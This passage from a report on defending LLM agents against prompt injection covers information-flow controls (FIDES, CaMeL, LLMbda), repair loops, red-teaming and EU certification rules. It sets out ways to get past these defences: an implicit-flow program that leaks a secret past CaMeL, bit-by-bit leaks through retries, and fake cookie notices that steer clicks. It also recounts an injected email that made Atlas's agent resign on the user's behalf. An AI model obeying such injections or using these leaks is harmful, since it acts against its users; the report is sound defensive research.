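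{user, manager, Ben} ∩ {user, manager} ∩ {user, stranger} = {user}.

A strict policy would refuse to send this summary to the manager, even though the user asked for it. The developer could drop the rule about readers whenever trusted text alone led to the action, because, as Costa and colleagues note, one can then assume any disclosure was intentional. But the summary would still contain whatever the reading model put in it.

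### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES on these ideas. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. It can read the results of earlier actions if they are at least as trustworthy as what it has already read. Less trustworthy results go into variables that it can pass on but not read. FIDES checks each action before carrying it out. The basic policy requires a trusted origin for any action with consequences and allows information to go only to its permitted readers. A developer can relax the first rule, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to draw on a web page.

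Some requests can't work this way, because the next step depends on what an email contains, as in "check my latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to my calendar". FIDES can restrict the reading model to a yes-or-no answer and show that answer to the planner. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A stranger could still get a fake meeting into the calendar. The policy also needs an exception for the yes-or-no answer, since it comes from untrusted text.

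Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 36 attacker goals and 97 simulated user tasks covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o and an attacker who knew which tools were available, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks none did. An ordinary agent with the same checks also blocked every attack, so the main advantage of FIDES over that agent is usefulness. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

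| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Part of the remaining loss was due to GPT-4o, which often confused variables or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

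However, a better model won't recover all of the loss. The steps depend on the data in 5% of the office tasks, but about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. The checks block these tasks by design, because an attacker could have written the file.

The researchers reached the figure of zero successful attacks by inspecting and reclassifying three that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes against FIDES with checks. Across all the agents, the cases they set aside included attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. They also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a developer doesn't have a list of the fields that attackers will use. The test is good evidence that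 the rules work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often developers would get them right.

The attacks were also fixed texts. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a detector, but it matters less here because the model that reads the attacks has no tools, and rewording an attack can't give it any. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a mislabelled field or a gap in the policy, and the benchmark didn't test for either.

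CaMeL loses usefulness in much the same way. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved its utility. Anyone quoting a completion rate for such a system should therefore say whether the checks were on.

### What labels miss

Since a monitor cannot enforce a ban on leaks exactly, designers have to choose between a stricter rule and a weaker one. FIDES enforces a weaker rule called explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from copying a secret to where outsiders can read it, but not from revealing information about the secret through its choice of actions. For example, if the agent sends a particular notice only to customers with a large balance, anyone who sees the notice learns that the customer's balance is large. Costa and colleagues considered a rule that would also prevent this, but it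 would more or less forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

CaMeL does try to catch such leaks. If a program sends an email only when the balance exceeds some threshold, CaMeL treats the sending itself as depending on a secret and blocks it. Garby and colleagues show that a slightly longer program gets around this:

1. Set *a* and *b* to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *a* to false.
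3. If *a* is true, set *b* to false.
4. If *b* is true, send the email.

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret actually changes it. If the balance is high, step 2 changes *a* and marks it. Step 3 then doesn't run, so *b* stays true and unmarked, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, step 3 sets *b* to false and no email goes out. The recipient can therefore tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives, a trick computer scientists have known for decades.

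An attacker can't write the program in CaMeL directly and would need the planner to produce one of this shape, which limits the danger. The second leak that Garby and colleagues found is outside the program. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that tries again after a failure, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt can then reveal one bit, a single yes or no. Because nothing tracks the loop, an attacker who can keep it going could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

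Their answer is a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved that for any program in the language, including one that a model writes while running, changing the secret inputs does not change the probabilities of the public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, and it covers the same interpreter that calls the model. A programmer can still override a label, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find. On the banking tasks, with enforcement always on, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This is the most complete guarantee so far for an agent that writes its own code. But it only limits where labelled data can go, so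 a benchmark can count an attack as successful even if no data went where the labels forbid.

Other researchers have extended CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts it to several cooperating agents but still has the first leak, because it uses the same interpreter. *CaMeLoT* also checks the program before it runs, using rules about the order of events and about what must eventually happen. Monitors of Schneider's kind can't enforce the second type of rule, but his limits don't apply to software that analyses a program's text in advance.

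### When the attacker chooses the branch

A fixed program can contain branches, and untrusted text may determine which one runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They built a CaMeL-style agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since the planner is not allowed to see the screen, it must plan in advance for every situation it expects. Its programs contain about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the agent retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this restriction.

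Most such programs include a step like "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The reading model classifies the ad as a notice, the program clicks on the ad to close it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Every step was in the program, so the guarantee about the program still holds.

With the email assistant, a policy could stop many such detours by checking the recipient or the tags. But a click has only a position on the screen, and the same click might log in, delete a file or follow a link. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, or asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw. They also designed attacks to exploit the weaknesses of each check. They expect any defence against branch steering on a screen to be probabilistic, so the security of this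 kind of agent again depends partly on a detector.

### What the user still has to trust

For the email assistant, a well-built system of this kind can guarantee that no text from a stranger adds an action to the plan, and that data never goes directly to someone the policy excludes. The guarantee rests on a proof about ordinary software, and it holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet. It assumes that the user's request is genuine, which may be false if the user has pasted in text from a website. It also assumes that the labels and the policy are correct and that every route out of the system passes through the monitor.

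This guarantee does not ensure that the summary is true. The stranger's email could cause the reading model to return an empty summary, leave out an urgent message, or falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank details. If the user acts on the summary, the attack has succeeded without any forbidden action. The summary sent to the manager could also contain a new injection aimed at the manager's assistant.

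Someone also has to write the labels and policies, and it is easy to make mistakes. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but Costa and colleagues point out that the email may have been shared more widely. They suggest that a system could raise a document's label to "trusted" after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that doing this too freely would weaken the guarantee. By default, FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. This is unsafe if the mail program automatically loads images, because a reply could contain an image address with private data in it, and displaying the reply would send that data to the attacker's server. FIDES can check replies too, but the developer has to know that this check is needed.

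When a policy blocks an action the user may have wanted, the system can ask the user to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is bearable at a desk but considerably harder over a voice interface. They also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user could miss data hidden in a message as invisible characters. A monitor that asks only when a rule would otherwise block an action should interrupt less than one that asks about every action. But if it asks each time the user wants a summary sent to the manager, the user will probably soon approve these requests without reading them.

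## Can detection and repair keep pace with attackers?

Some attacks on the email assistant will probably succeed whatever its developer proves or tests, so the developer also has to plan for repairs. Apostol Vassilev, whose theorem about guardrails came up earlier, gives practical advice on this in NIST's press release. He recommends three measures:

- red teams (testers who play the attacker) that constantly look for new adversarial prompts before real attackers find them;
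- continuous updates that harden the guardrails against each new prompt;
- operational resilience, which means planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Vassilev wants these measures to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. He doesn't expect them to stop every attack. This aim is more modest than certainty, and it makes sense even if his theorem doesn't prove what he claims. Whether defenders can achieve it depends mainly on how long repairs take and how much each one covers.

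### The exposure window

Closed-loop response is a repeating cycle of observing attacks, containing them, repairing the defence, checking the repair and deploying it. The exposure window runs from the time an attack first works to the time its repair is in force everywhere. If the steps follow one another, its length is the sum of their delays:

*W* = *T*(observe) + *T*(contain) + *T*(repair) + *T*(check) + *T*(deploy).

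Suppose a stranger finds an email that makes the assistant forward private messages. The developer takes ten days to notice, one day to switch off forwarding, one day to retrain the model, three days to check it and five days to get the new version to every customer, for a total of 20 days. Halving the time it takes to notice would save five days, while halving the retraining time would save only half a day. Switching off forwarding stops most of the harm after 11 days, but honest users lose the feature for the remaining nine.

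Identifying the source of an attack can take longer than the attack itself. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

If an attack succeeds *k* times a day for *W* days and each success does damage *L*, the total damage is about *k* × *L* × *W*. At 50 successes a day, the forwarding attack would succeed 1,000 times in 20 days, or 550 times if the developer switches off forwarding on day 11. This estimate assumes a steady stream of attacks. An attacker who wants one particular contract needs only one success, which may come in the first hour.

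### When a loop limits harm

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences against jailbreaks within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a model that resists all of them. They also discussed when this would limit misuse.

The developer has to notice a new jailbreak before malicious users do much with it. This is more likely if most of the people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use similar methods to the malicious ones, and if the developer pays them to report what they find. The repair then has to stop variants of the attack too, because attackers will modify it. Each failure also has to be fairly harmless. If a single reply can cause serious harm, Peng and colleagues think rapid response alone may be inadequate. Rapid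 response works better against misuse that takes many exchanges, or when people tend to try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before something dangerous.

An injected email that makes the assistant send advertisements to all of the user's contacts meets these conditions fairly well. The recipients will complain, the damage is small, and the attacker has to repeat the attack to profit from it. An email that makes the assistant forward one confidential contract does not meet them, because the user may see only a normal summary and the disclosure can't be undone. Fixed rules outside the model can make some attacks of the second kind meet the conditions by limiting what a compromised assistant can do.

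### Clearing a finite list of attacks

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated testing and repair would eventually stop every attack on a finite list. They assume the following:

1. Every attack that still works has at least some fixed chance ε of turning up in each round of testing.
2. The defender repairs every attack that turns up before the next round.
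3. Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

An attack then survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)*ᵗ*. Adding this up over *N* attacks gives

Pr[some attack still works after *t* rounds] ≤ *N*(1 − ε)*ᵗ*.

This shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually finishes. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.001, about 9,900 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left.

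The average can be calculated exactly if each round turns up one attack at random, with all of them equally likely. Take three attacks. The first round always finds one that still works. After that repair, a round finds a new one with probability 2/3, which takes 1.5 rounds on average, and the last one takes three. The total is 5.5 rounds. For *N* attacks, the average is

*N* · *H*ₙ, where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

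Repairing all 1,000 attacks takes about 7,500 rounds, including rounds that turn up an attack the defender has already repaired. The first 900 attacks take about 2,300 rounds and the last 100 take about 5,200.

If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of equal size, and a repair for one attack stops its whole family, the same formula with ten in place of 1,000 gives about 29 rounds. Repairing the attacks one at a time would take much longer even if every round ran ten times as fast, so the breadth of a repair can matter far more than its speed.

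### Do the assumptions hold?

It is hard to ensure that every attack keeps some chance of being found. The attack generator from He and colleagues mostly varied two templates, so it may have had almost no chance of finding anything very different. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender is still certain to find a particular attack eventually if the chance of finding it falls slowly enough. A chance of 1/*t* in round *t*, starting with round 2, is enough, but if the chance is 1/*t*², there is a 50% probability that the defender never finds the attack.

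Repairs can also fail. The model can account for this as long as a failed repair doesn't damage earlier ones. If only one repair in four works, the estimated time is four times as long. The assumption that later updates preserve old repairs is harder to defend for a machine-learning system, because training changes weights that affect many behaviours at once. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted a model's existing safety training.

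There may be infinitely many attacks. Suppose a defender works through an endless list of them, repairing the system against the first in round one, the second in round two, and so on. Each attack eventually stops working, but after any round infinitely many still work, and an attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan use this example to distinguish eventual protection against each attack from protection against all of them at once.

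Limiting the length of emails makes their number finite, but there are still 10⁴⁰⁰ possible hundred-word emails, too many for a defender to check. The set of possible inputs can also grow while the defender is checking it. When developers let models accept longer inputs, they enabled many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour.

The defender's best hope is therefore that attacks fall into a manageable number of families. Nobody knows how many families of prompt injection there are, or whether one repair can stop every attack in a family. A developer whose red team has found nothing new for a month can't tell whether the team has found every attack or the remaining ones are just hard to find.

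### Making attacks cost too much

Majumdar and Chavan also model Vassilev's economic aim as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for flaws, if at all.

Both then race to find the same flaw. If the defender finds flaws at rate *m* and the attacker at rate *s*, the attacker wins with probability *s*/(*s* + *m*). After a win, the attacker gains *v* per day until the defender repairs the flaw, which takes 1/μ days on average. Let *r* be the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort and *c* the cost of a unit of effort. It pays the attacker not to search exactly when

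*m* · μ ≥ *v* · *r* / *c*.

The formula multiplies the speed of discovery by the speed of repair, so the defender can make up for being slow at one by getting faster at the other. With *v* = 4 and *r* = *c* = 1, the product has to reach 4 to deter an attack. If *m* and μ are both 1, the attacker does best by searching as fast as the defender, and wins half the races. Doubling both rates deters the attack, and so does making either of them four times as fast. These numbers only illustrate the formula, and Majumdar and Chavan did not take them from real attacks.

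In some cases the defender's cheapest option is to accept some successful attacks and repair the system faster, rather than pay to deter attackers. In one example with a lower cost of attack, two ways of spending the defender's money both leave the attacker with a 58% chance of success, but the one that also buys faster repair cuts the average time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 units.

Repair speed matters so much in the formula because the attacker earns money for as long as the flaw stays open. That assumption fits someone who sends spam through other people's assistants, but not someone who steals a contract and gets a lump sum *B* at once. The condition for deterrence then becomes *m* ≥ *B* · *r* / *c*. Since μ drops out, faster repair doesn't deter this attacker, and the defender has to find the flaw first.

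### Loops that researchers have tested

Peng and colleagues tested their proposal with six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they took one successful example and had an LLM write 1,000 variations aimed at different harmful goals. They trained a filter on these variations and on harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless prompts as before. On new attacks of the same kinds, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240. When the researchers altered the attacks, for instance by translating words or using a different code, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

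Much of the improvement came from the generated variations. Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time on average across both sets with the variations, compared with 12% without them. Filters made of text patterns, in effect signatures, did well on the original kinds of attack but lost more of their advantage on the altered ones.

A 15-fold reduction would turn a success rate of 48% into 3.2%, which won't stop an attacker who can keep trying. The researchers wrote the altered attacks themselves, so the test doesn't show what attackers would have done after seeing the new filter. They also assumed that someone would recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The results are from November 2024 and concern models that are now old. Later systems were designed to automate more of the loop.

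*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to detect new attacks. In its tests, an existing filter, LlamaGuard-8B, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The paper's own filter measures how far each input lies from its training data and retrains on inputs that are unusually far away. Across several new attacks, it took a median of two updates to reach its best performance, and 38 in the slowest case. Each update is one training step, so these numbers don't show how long a repair takes.

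This kind of alarm misses attacks that look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and describes a loop that the security company Sangfor uses in its own product. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests and published research. For harmful topics that the filter has never seen, software looks for groups of conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. The software passes a group to staff once the group contains at least 30 conversations, and by then the filter may already have let many of them through.

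Once the staff confirm a threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the filter and test it. Half of the examples are harmless. For a new topic such as gambling, the harmless examples include requests for advice on avoiding it, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the whole subject. The agents also give more weight to the kind of mistake the current filter makes most, because a filter's errors on unfamiliar material tend to be mostly of one kind.

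Ming and colleagues report that the filter adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The earlier manual process took between a few days and a couple of weeks for each threat, with 40 to 90 hours of work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. These are the company's own figures, and they probably leave out the time it took to notice each threat, since a round starts when staff confirm one. They are still good evidence that retraining a small filter need not be the slowest step.

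### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

A developer can shorten the window further by finding attacks before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuous process for doing this in Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user.

1. An LLM trained as an attacker writes an injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent.
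2. The simulator returns a full record of what the agent thought and did, and the attacker uses this to improve the injection. It can repeat this several times before settling on a final version.
3. When the attacker discovers a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding safeguards.
4. OpenAI sends the improved agent to users.

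OpenAI's automated attacker found an attack that used an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a newly trained model to all Atlas users.

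OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to users. If it finds an attack first, OpenAI may repair the agent before the attack does any harm. But OpenAI hasn't published how long a cycle takes or how often attacks succeed before and after a repair, so nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens. The company concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams aimed at people. Like Vassilev, it hopes to keep making attacks harder.

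Some outside experts doubt that the loop addresses the main problem. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido said that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wants much clearer limits on what the agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. Retraining doesn't provide such limits, but the loop could still prevent a lot of harm, as spam filters do. Old attacks work poorly on the newest models, which suggests that repeated training has some lasting effect.

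### Checking a repair before everyone gets it

A developer in a hurry may skip the checks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers broadly, instead of to a small group first. The update crashed Windows computers around the world and did more damage to customers than many attacks would have.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025), by Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco, cites this failure among several by security vendors. Their system for protecting LLMs tries to avoid such accidents by running two kinds of update at different speeds.

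The quick kind of repair is a signature, a pattern used to block prompts that match a known attack. Every night, software searches research papers and security blogs for new attacks, scores them by urgency and passes the most urgent to an analyst, who writes a signature if the attack has a recognizable pattern. The team runs the signature against its whole collection of prompts to see what else it would block, then releases it to customers gradually. A signature won't catch many rewordings of the attack, but its side effects are easy to predict, so it can block the known version while the team works on a better repair.

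The slower kind of update is a retrained detection model, which takes several days to weeks to release because it may behave differently on prompts unrelated to the attack. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it processes real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. If the results look good, customers move to it gradually. The old version stays available unchanged, so the team can switch back at once. Swanda and colleagues give no measured response times, but the design seems sensible, since only the slow update needs the long checks.

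Checks also have to confirm that old repairs still work. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping two growing collections, one of attacks that the filter must block and one of harmless prompts that it must let through. Every new version has to pass both. These tests don't cover attacks outside the collection. A model whose answers vary has to pass each case more than once.

### How ordinary software compares

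Defenders of ordinary software have used this loop of detection and repair for decades, and attackers often move faster than they do. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examines public records of software flaws. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) discusses a report by the telecommunications company Verizon on how quickly organisations fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

| Interval | Latest figure | Change over time |
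|---|---|---|
| From a researcher's report to the vendor's fix (Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme) | Yearly median of 96 to 119 days | No clear change since 2016 |
| From publication of a flaw to its listing as exploited (US agency CISA; flaws listed within 90 days) | Yearly median of 2 to 5 days | No clear change since 2022 |
| From the vendor's fix to the first observed attack (security firm Mandiant) | Average of −7 days in 2025 (estimate) | 63 days in 2018–2019 |
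| Time for organisations to fix a known exploited flaw completely (Verizon) | Median of 43 days in 2025 | 32 days the year before |

Mandiant's negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came a week before the fix. The rows cover different sets of flaws, so subtracting one from another would not give an exposure window. CISA's list, for instance, includes only the minority of flaws that attackers have used. Even so, attackers often use these flaws long before most organisations have installed the fix.

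Verizon also found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and had not started fixing 16%. According to the security firm Qualys, which contributed data, the median time to close a finding after detecting it stayed at nine days, but the number of findings grew by 78%.

AI may give defenders more flaws to fix. The number of newly published flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Lbath and colleagues think this is consistent with AI systems finding more flaws, although few records name the tool that found them. Outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. In demonstrations, AI systems have turned a published fix into a working attack within hours, but public records don't yet show attackers getting faster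 overall.

Unlike these defenders, the provider of a hosted AI model can update every user at once by replacing a filter or a model on its own servers. Sangfor's figure for a new filter is less than a day, whereas a patch for ordinary client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. The advantage disappears if customers run their own copies of the model, because each of them then has to install the update.

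A repair usually achieves more in ordinary software than in a machine-learning model. In one study, only about 7% of security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Engineers can sometimes eliminate a whole family of flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76% of the flaws in Google's Android system in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, as developers moved to programming languages that prevent such errors. Retraining a model against one kind of injection usually makes related attacks less likely to work, but it doesn't rule them out.

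If the email assistant is hosted, its provider can probably keep pace with attackers who send the same injection to thousands of people. Some recipients will notice, and the provider can block the known version quickly and deploy a retrained filter within days. The provider can't expect to keep pace with an attacker who tests an injection on a private copy of the assistant and then sends one email to one person, unless its own red team has already found that attack.

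Sistany also argues that organisations first fix the flaws that take the least work, so the ones left open include many design flaws, which take more work to change and are often valuable to attackers. Something similar may happen with the email assistant. Each round of retraining may address the attacks that are easiest to find and train against without fixing the flaw that makes them possible, which is that the assistant receives instructions and data in a single stream of text.

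## What do today's standards, laws and audits attest?

A conventional security certificate covers only one version of a product, and retraining a model produces a new version. Standards bodies and lawmakers have therefore mostly turned to checking how a developer works. That evidence can remain valid after an update, but a developer with good procedures can still sell an assistant that a stranger can manipulate by email.

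### How a product certificate works

Common Criteria, set out in the standard ISO/IEC 15408, is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. To get a firewall certified, a company goes through roughly these steps.

1. It writes a security target, which lists the threats the firewall should counter, the functions that counter them, and the assumptions about its surroundings, for instance that only trusted staff can touch the machine.
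2. It names the exact version and configuration for evaluation.
3. It chooses a level of effort. The traditional levels run from EAL1, where evaluators do some basic checks, to EAL7, where the developer also has to supply a mathematical description of the design.
4. An independent laboratory evaluates the product against the target, and a national body reviews the work and issues the certificate.
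5. When the company changes the firewall, it analyses how the change affects security. The national body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major one needs a new evaluation.

The security target contains a policy and a threat model, so a buyer can find out exactly what the evaluators checked. A higher level means that they checked it more thoroughly, not that the product withstands more kinds of attack. In 2002, Microsoft obtained level EAL4 for Windows 2000 against requirements that assumed users were not hostile, so the certificate, though accurate, was little help to someone who wanted to connect the computer to the open internet.

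### What each part becomes for a model

In the recruiter's system described earlier, an LLM scores job applications, and an applicant may hide instructions in a CV. The system's security target might include the policy that hidden instructions never change a score. To check this, an evaluator would need to know what score the CV deserved without them, and reasonable recruiters would disagree about that. A narrower target would be easier to evaluate, for example that the software around the model accepts only a number from 1 to 10 and never sends an email. But it wouldn't cover hidden instructions that change a score, which are the attack that worries the recruiter most.

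The list of threats is also a problem. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that machine-learning researchers and security teams mean different things by "threat model". Researchers mean a mathematical assumption, most often that the attacker makes only small changes to an input, while security teams mean a finding about what attackers can do or have done. Someone who has permission to alter a file can usually alter all of it, so an evaluator could carefully test a system against a threat that no real applicant poses.

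Naming the evaluated version is easier, because a model's weights are a file that anyone can identify exactly. But the system's behaviour also depends on the developer's instructions, filters and tools, and the provider of a hosted system can change any of these at any time.

More evaluation effort also establishes less about a model than about a firewall. Evaluators can read more of a firewall's code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, so most of the extra effort goes into tests. If the model passes every test, doubling the number of tests halves the upper limit they can establish for its failure rate, and that limit applies only to inputs like the ones tested.

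Changes made after certification are probably the hardest part. A programmer who changes a firewall's log format can argue that the code for blocking traffic is untouched. Retraining adjusts weights that affect many behaviours at once, so a developer can't make that argument, and every retraining looks like a major change. If an evaluation takes six months and the developer retrains monthly, the certificate will be for a model six versions old.

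Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe, in *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by comparison with aviation, where certification is meant to confirm that software performs as guaranteed on all possible inputs. They argue that nobody can currently certify a machine-learning model this way. A certificate of robustness is no substitute, they add, because a robust model can be consistently wrong. They recommend audits as the feasible next step. An audit, in their terms, checks a system against a list of requirements but does not guarantee the results, as a certification would.

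### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring. The recruiter's system would probably qualify, but the email assistant probably wouldn't. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach and maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so the Act requires a test result for accuracy.

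For cybersecurity, Article 15 requires the system to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. But the protective measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The article sets no maximum rate of successful attacks and doesn't specify how skilled or persistent an attacker the system must withstand.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruiter's, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The regulation's preamble cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

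#### The standards behind it

Standards turn words like "appropriate" into requirements an engineer can follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, then the Commission reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

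The first of these standards, EN 18286, is about quality management, meaning a company's documented procedures for developing, checking and maintaining its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with the Act, especially Article 17, which covers such procedures. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that the standard has applied since 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision. The standard attests a process that doesn't depend on a particular model, so a company can retrain every month and still conform.

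The standard meant to support Article 15's cybersecurity rules, prEN 18282, is less advanced. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers poisoned training data, poisoned models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks and to limit their consequences, which is close to the repair loop in the previous section. It also has clauses on which events in a system's life should trigger new tests, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and what counts as an acceptable result. A provider that follows it would therefore have test results as well as evidence of a process.

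The draft's introduction states that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and disclaims any guarantee against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences change quickly, but it means that two conforming systems could have very different protections.

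The draft gives LLMs relatively little space, with about a page on threats to generative models compared with about two on poisoned training data alone. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude a CV that an attacker wrote from scratch. Its separate definition of indirect prompt injection does cover hidden instructions in a CV.

Public comment on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft's entry at DIN, the German standards body. If this stage goes well, AI standards can skip the formal vote under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Any comments on a standard that skips the vote wait for the next version. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*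 reports that several standards were expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they were late. If the cybersecurity standard is among them, the recruiter's supplier would have about seven months to apply it.

#### After an update or a new attack

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own system, without an outside laboratory, and signs a declaration that it conforms. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but for systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider might try to fit routine retraining into this exception, and it is unclear how far regulators would allow that.

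A newly found attack doesn't automatically cancel the declaration. The provider has to monitor the system in use, correct it if it no longer meets the requirements, and report serious incidents. How quickly the provider can repair the system then matters more than the original assessment.

The 2026 amendment also added a ban that is closer to a security policy than Article 15 is. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system made for other purposes is also banned if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. They must account for known misuse and for foreseeable workarounds that need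 no significant technical modification. If people are seen getting around them anyway, the provider should take reasonable steps to correct this.

In effect, this is an accuracy-bounded policy with a duty to repair, although no one has said how small the likelihood must be. It can be this specific because the forbidden output is fairly easy to describe, and the preamble excludes cartoons. It is much harder to recognise a score that a hidden instruction has influenced.

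### Baseline requirements and outside auditors

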